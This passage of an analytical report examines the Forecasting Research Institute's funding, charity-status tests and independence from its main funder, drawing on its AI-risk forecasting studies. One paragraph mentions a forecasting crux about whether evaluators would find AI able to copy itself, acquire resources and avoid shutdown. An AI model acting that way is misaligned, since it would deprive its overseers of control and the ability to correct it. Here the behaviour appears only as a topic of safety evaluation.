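For 2027, FRI can pass the public support test on its support from either 2023 to 2027 or 2022 to 2026. Passing on the 2023–2027 figures would also secure its status for 2028, under the rule described in the IRS's *Implementation of Form 990* (2011). If FRI failed for both periods, including under the 10% alternative, and did not qualify as a public charity on any other ground, it would become a private foundation from the start of 2027.

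The $10.08 million award of February 2025 could raise or lower the ratio, depending on who pays it. The estimates here assume that FRI records the full amount in 2025 and receives nothing else through 2027. If Good Ventures pays all of it, the ratio falls to about 15% for 2022–2026 and 20% for 2023–2027. FRI would then need the 10% alternative, and its small fundraising effort and narrow donor base would not help its case. If a public charity pays all of it, the ratio rises to about 69% for the earlier period and 96% for the later one.

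Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute* (2025) lists the award as two grants, so a mixture is possible. About $3.4 million through a public charity would bring the 2022–2026 ratio to one third. FRI would have more trouble using the rule that lets organisations leave "unusual grants" out of the calculation, because such a grant must be unexpected because of its size, and this one followed an earlier multi-million-dollar award from the same funder.

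The award makes FRI more dependent on Coefficient Giving, whoever pays it. Under the same assumptions, awards linked to that funder would make up about 93% of FRI's contributions from 2022 to 2025. Each additional $1 million from other donors in 2025 would lower that share by about five percentage points.

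## What the results and the parties' statements show about independence

Several of FRI's results go against what its funder believes, which makes its dependence on that one funder somewhat less of a concern. The clearest evidence of the funder's influence is in how FRI ran one study in 2023. That influence is hardest to assess in FRI's confidential work.

A funder can shape research without dictating answers. The table lists five ways this could happen and the evidence that would point to each.

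| Channel | Evidence that would suggest influence |
|---|---|
| Choice of questions | FRI avoids topics that could weaken the funder's case, such as AI's benefits |
| Choice of participants | The funder's staff pick forecasters, or people close to the funder are over-represented |
| Publication | FRI holds back unwelcome results, or its summaries are more alarming than its data |
| Staff and social ties | People move between the two organisations, or the funder's staff comment on drafts |
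| Need for renewal | Results drift towards the funder's view before a large grant, or money dries up after unwelcome findings |

### The tournament's results and the prize

The median superforecaster in the XPT gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. For an AI catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, the figures were 2.13% and 12%. Few participants changed their minds over four months of discussion. FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk.

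These results were awkward for Open Philanthropy. FRI also fed the superforecasters' answers into a model by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. The model estimates when AI developers will be able to afford the computing power for a "transformative" system. With the superforecasters' figures for computing costs, spending and algorithmic progress, it gave a median date of about 2090. Cotra herself had put the median at 2050 in 2020 and at 2040 in 2022. FRI noted that actual computing prices were already closer to Cotra's forecast than to the superforecasters'.

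Open Philanthropy responded by awarding FRI the $75,000 prize. Schukraft wrote that the XPT's results "constitute the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". Open Philanthropy had just run a contest, which drew 135 entries, for arguments that might change its views on AI. FRI's prize was separate but had the same purpose, and was larger than the contest's first prizes of $50,000.

The prize is good evidence that Open Philanthropy tolerates dissent, but much weaker evidence that FRI can dissent while Open Philanthropy funds it, because the tournament ended before Open Philanthropy recommended its first grants to FRI. The write-up is somewhat better evidence, since FRI published it in July 2023, about seven months after the $6.3 million award, and could have softened it. But 169 participants knew about the tournament, so FRI could hardly have withheld the results.

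The 2025 journal article is better evidence of independence. Karger and colleagues report that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and overestimated how worried other participants were. They suggest that people look for confirming evidence when no outcome will soon prove them wrong. This account of the believers is unflattering, although FRI had by then received millions from a funder that shares their concern.

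Two other facts make the XPT's headline numbers less of a challenge to the funder than they seem. Both superforecasters and experts still favoured AI when asked where extra resources for reducing existential risk should go, so a grantmaker could accept the low estimates and keep its AI programme. The expert sample also drew heavily on the effective altruism movement. About 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. If people in that movement worry more about AI than other experts do, the experts' 3% estimate is higher than a broader sample would have given.

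### The study in which the funder took part

Open Philanthropy was much more involved in the follow-up study of forecasters who disagree about AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe eight weeks of work in April and May 2023 by 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The funder's staff contributed in several ways:

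- They recommended people for the concerned group, before FRI searched more widely.
- They suggested reading on AI risk for the sceptics, who also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy.
- One of them took part in the question-and-answer sessions on AI risk that FRI held, mostly for sceptics.
- Karnofsky and Benjamin Tereick, who announced Open Philanthropy's forecasting programme, commented on the report.

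FRI disclosed all of this, but through its help the funder still influenced who argued for its view and what the other side read. The one-sided preparation has a reasonable explanation. Critics of the XPT had complained that superforecasters never encountered the best arguments for AI risk, so FRI set out to present those arguments to them and see how they responded.

Neither group's forecasts changed much. The sceptics put in a median of 80 hours, compared with 31 for the concerned group. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. (The definition covered extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years.) The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Six of its members lowered their forecasts and none raised them, though three of the six attributed the change to policymakers and the public paying more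 attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. If the design favoured the funder's arguments, the small change in the sceptics' forecasts is even stronger evidence that those arguments don't persuade them.

FRI and the participants also came up with about 250 possible cruxes, mostly events that might happen by 2030. To test a crux, FRI asked each person how likely the event was and what they would believe about AI risk if it happened. For example, a concerned participant might put the risk at 25% and the chance of the event at 20%. If the event would lower their risk estimate to 6.2%, its absence must raise the estimate to 29.7%, because the two estimates, weighted by probability, have to average 25% (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%). A good crux is expected to change people's estimates a lot, and the best cruxes for settling a dispute also bring the two sides closer.

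One of the strongest was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Even the answer to this question would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Open Philanthropy later funded very similar tests through its grants for red-line and tripwire evaluations. It may have taken the idea from FRI, or both may have taken it from the wider debate about AI safety.

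One finding does suit the funder. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes, including a large fall in population or very low well-being, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Rosenberg and colleagues put these numbers in their abstract, which makes the two groups look closer than they are about this century. But a participant's suggestion prompted the survey that produced the numbers, and the report also shows that the groups disagreed widely about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

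Open Philanthropy recommended its largest award to FRI in February 2025, after FRI had published the unwelcome results of both the XPT and the disagreement study. This is probably the best evidence against the idea that FRI must please its funder to survive, but it concerns the old forecasting programme, which has closed.

### What LEAP asks and what it finds

LEAP's early results do not lean clearly towards the funder's view. Murphy and colleagues, funded by Open Philanthropy and Craig Falls, found that the median expert expected much slower progress than the heads of leading AI companies. Groups of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts, and superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts. This comparison is a limited test of independence, though, because a panel can expect slower progress than company heads do and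 still agree with Open Philanthropy that AI is dangerous.

The panel's forecasts of catastrophe are a more direct test. FRI collected them in May and June 2026 and asked for separate estimates under slow and rapid AI progress. FRI defined a catastrophe as it had in the XPT. These are the median expert's answers in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026):

| AI-related catastrophe | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
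|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Even the 10% is below the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming rapid progress. The two panels have different members, and the questions may differ in detail, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts became less concerned. But it does suggest that FRI did not fill LEAP with people who share the funder's fears.

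The same survey produced a headline that sounds more alarming. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, of a major harm event by 2050, defined as at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure. That threshold is far below extinction, and readers who see only the headline could easily miss the difference.

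FRI's choice of questions is fairly balanced. When it published its forecasts of harm, it announced that the next survey would cover benefits. It then reported in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* that rapid AI progress could mean over a million fewer deaths from certain diseases and ten more years of life expectancy. An institute trying to build a case for its funder would have little reason to ask about benefits.

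The panel now expects somewhat larger effects from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers given nine months apart on a ten-level scale of technological importance. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. FRI asked the same people both times, so a change in the panel's membership cannot explain the shift. The advances in AI between the two surveys are enough to explain it.

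FRI's summaries of LEAP have drawn two complaints. At the launch in November 2025, FRI reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The question had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best. An expert could expect 23% of the panel to choose that scenario and still think it very unlikely to be the most popular choice. Readers pointed this out, and FRI corrected the report and its launch post. The mistake also affected the slow scenario, so it did not favour the funder's view.

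The second complaint came from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that an FRI blog post made superforecasters sound more optimistic about AI's forecasting ability than the full report did. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the matter, but a slant would do the most damage in summaries, because few people read the full reports.

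LEAP also has some protection that the disagreement study lacked, because ten academics from outside FRI co-wrote its first paper. One of them is Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. These academics have their own reputations to protect and presumably depend less on FRI's next grant.

### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares these with the forecasts. Participants had badly underestimated AI, and superforecasters did so more than the experts:

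| AI result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

FRI led with the finding that the group least worried about AI was also more surprised by its progress, which helps the funder's side of the argument.

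FRI also reported results that make it harder to draw the conclusion that would suit its funder. A researcher who wanted to defend the funder's worldview could have reported only the XPT's AI benchmarks. Across all subjects, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that assumes current trends continue. People's accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so the short-run results do not show that the worried participants were right about extinction.

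### The 2026 dispute over forecasting

In 2026 Marcus Abramovitch, once the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, argued that effective altruists should stop funding forecasting. Abramovitch estimated that they had spent nearly $100 million on it, including tens of millions on FRI. Open Philanthropy's recorded awards to FRI total $18.3 million. Other charitable spending has results that anyone can look up, such as hens freed from cages and lives saved from malaria. Abramovitch said that forecasting had no comparable record of improving decisions, and that it kept its funding because it was fun and had become part of the movement's culture.

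Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, agreed with some of this. He called the accuracy of typical experts and superforecasters on AI progress underwhelming, and said that forecasting's impact had fallen far short of his hopes. But he argued that research like FRI's resembles a public good, such as the statistics site Our World in Data, whose benefits are real but spread out. He pointed to citations in the International AI Safety Report and to briefings for government agencies, and said that much of FRI's influence on decisions was confidential.

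Abramovitch replied that it is hard to persuade people of something when their jobs depend on not believing it. This applies to Rosenberg's judgement of FRI's value, but it doesn't show that FRI's forecasts are biased. Another commenter said that Rosenberg's defence depended mostly on AI, and that FRI should therefore compete with other AI safety projects for money. Rosenberg broadly accepted the comparison. FRI therefore has a financial interest in people thinking AI is important, whether its risk estimates are high or low.

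Four of Rosenberg's statements in this exchange bear directly on independence.

FRI has done commissioned research for Coefficient Giving's grantmaking. A grantmaker that uses forecasts to choose projects should want accurate ones, since flattering forecasts would lead it to waste money. But a client usually chooses the question and may be able to keep the answer private. Rosenberg did not describe the research or its terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether FRI was free to publish it.

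FRI advises AI companies on safeguards. These companies need outside estimates of risk, and FRI has relevant expertise. But an adviser that wants to keep its access has a reason to be tactful, and a company can quote only the estimates that suit it. This pressure would move FRI towards lower risk estimates, away from the funder's view.

One commenter complained that superforecasters are wrong about existential risk and that FRI's advice had plausibly made the companies' policies worse. The commenter cited the XPT's 1% estimate of extinction as if it were for AI alone, but it was the superforecasters' estimate for all causes combined. Rosenberg replied that FRI's work in this area mostly concerned biological and cybersecurity risks, on which superforecasters and specialists have tended to agree. This reply answers the point about extinction forecasts, but it does not show whether the advice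 improved the policies, because most of the details are secret.

FRI has shown its case studies of impact mainly to its funders, who judge how valuable the work was. Rosenberg cites confidentiality, which is a plausible reason for work with companies and national security officials. As a result, Coefficient Giving, which supplies most of the money, also sees most of the evidence that the money was well spent, and it has an interest in believing that its past grants worked. Eva Vivalt, an FRI director in 2024, suggested pooling non-public projects to make rough estimates of their effect, and offered to describe the situation privately to an outside observer. Briefing an observer with no stake in the grants would be an improvement.

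Rosenberg was surprised by how few experts in FRI's studies expected AI to transform the world soon, and plans to collect more forecasts from people who do. The plan makes scientific sense because FRI cannot find out which school of thought forecasts better if its samples include hardly anyone from one of them, and because its experts have already underestimated AI progress. The concern is that adding such people would move the panel's median towards the funder's view without anyone changing their mind. How FRI reports the new forecasts will show whether the scientific case or the concern is right. Separate results for each school would allow a fair comparison, while a single pooled median would be misleading.

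### Staff ties and safeguards

Luca Righetti is the clearest staff link between the two organisations. Righetti joined Open Philanthropy in December 2021, a year before FRI's first grants, according to the funder's *Luca Righetti*. GovAI's *Luca Righetti* lists Open Philanthropy as a former employer and Righetti's current job as senior research fellow at GovAI, a research centre on AI policy. Righetti also mentions a senior role at FRI in MATS's *Luca Righetti*, a mentor profile for an AI safety training programme. Rosenberg gives the title as senior adviser and says that Righetti co-wrote FRI's study of AI and biological risk.

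It is unclear whether Righetti had any part in Open Philanthropy's grants to FRI. Few people know both forecasting and AI-enabled bioweapons, so FRI had good reason to want Righetti's help. The tie matters mainly because people who have worked in the same places tend to find the same questions important.

Rosenberg's own links to the funder's circle are less clear. In its report on the disagreement study, FRI thanks Elie Hassenfeld for comments on a draft. Hassenfeld runs GiveWell, one of Open Philanthropy's founding partners. Such comments are an ordinary academic courtesy, but they show how close these organisations are.

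FRI's studies, the funder's announcements and the 2026 dispute document no case of Open Philanthropy changing, delaying or blocking an FRI result. This is weak evidence of independence, because outsiders would rarely learn of such a case, especially in confidential work.

Some research institutes state their funders' role openly. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) cites the Institute for Security and Technology's Intellectual Independence Policy in a note and says that the institute's supporters do not determine the report's conclusions. It is unclear whether FRI has a similar policy, or a general rule on releasing data or registering its analysis plans before seeing results. It is also unclear what Coefficient Giving requires its staff to disclose about their ties to grantees.

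FRI has been fairly open with its data. It released the XPT's raw forecasts, and its *adversarial collab* provides the anonymised data and code behind the disagreement study. Other researchers can therefore check the numbers in FRI's two most sensitive published studies, including the sceptics' move from 0.10% to 0.12%. The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, evaluated the XPT paper. A version of the disagreement study, Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis*.
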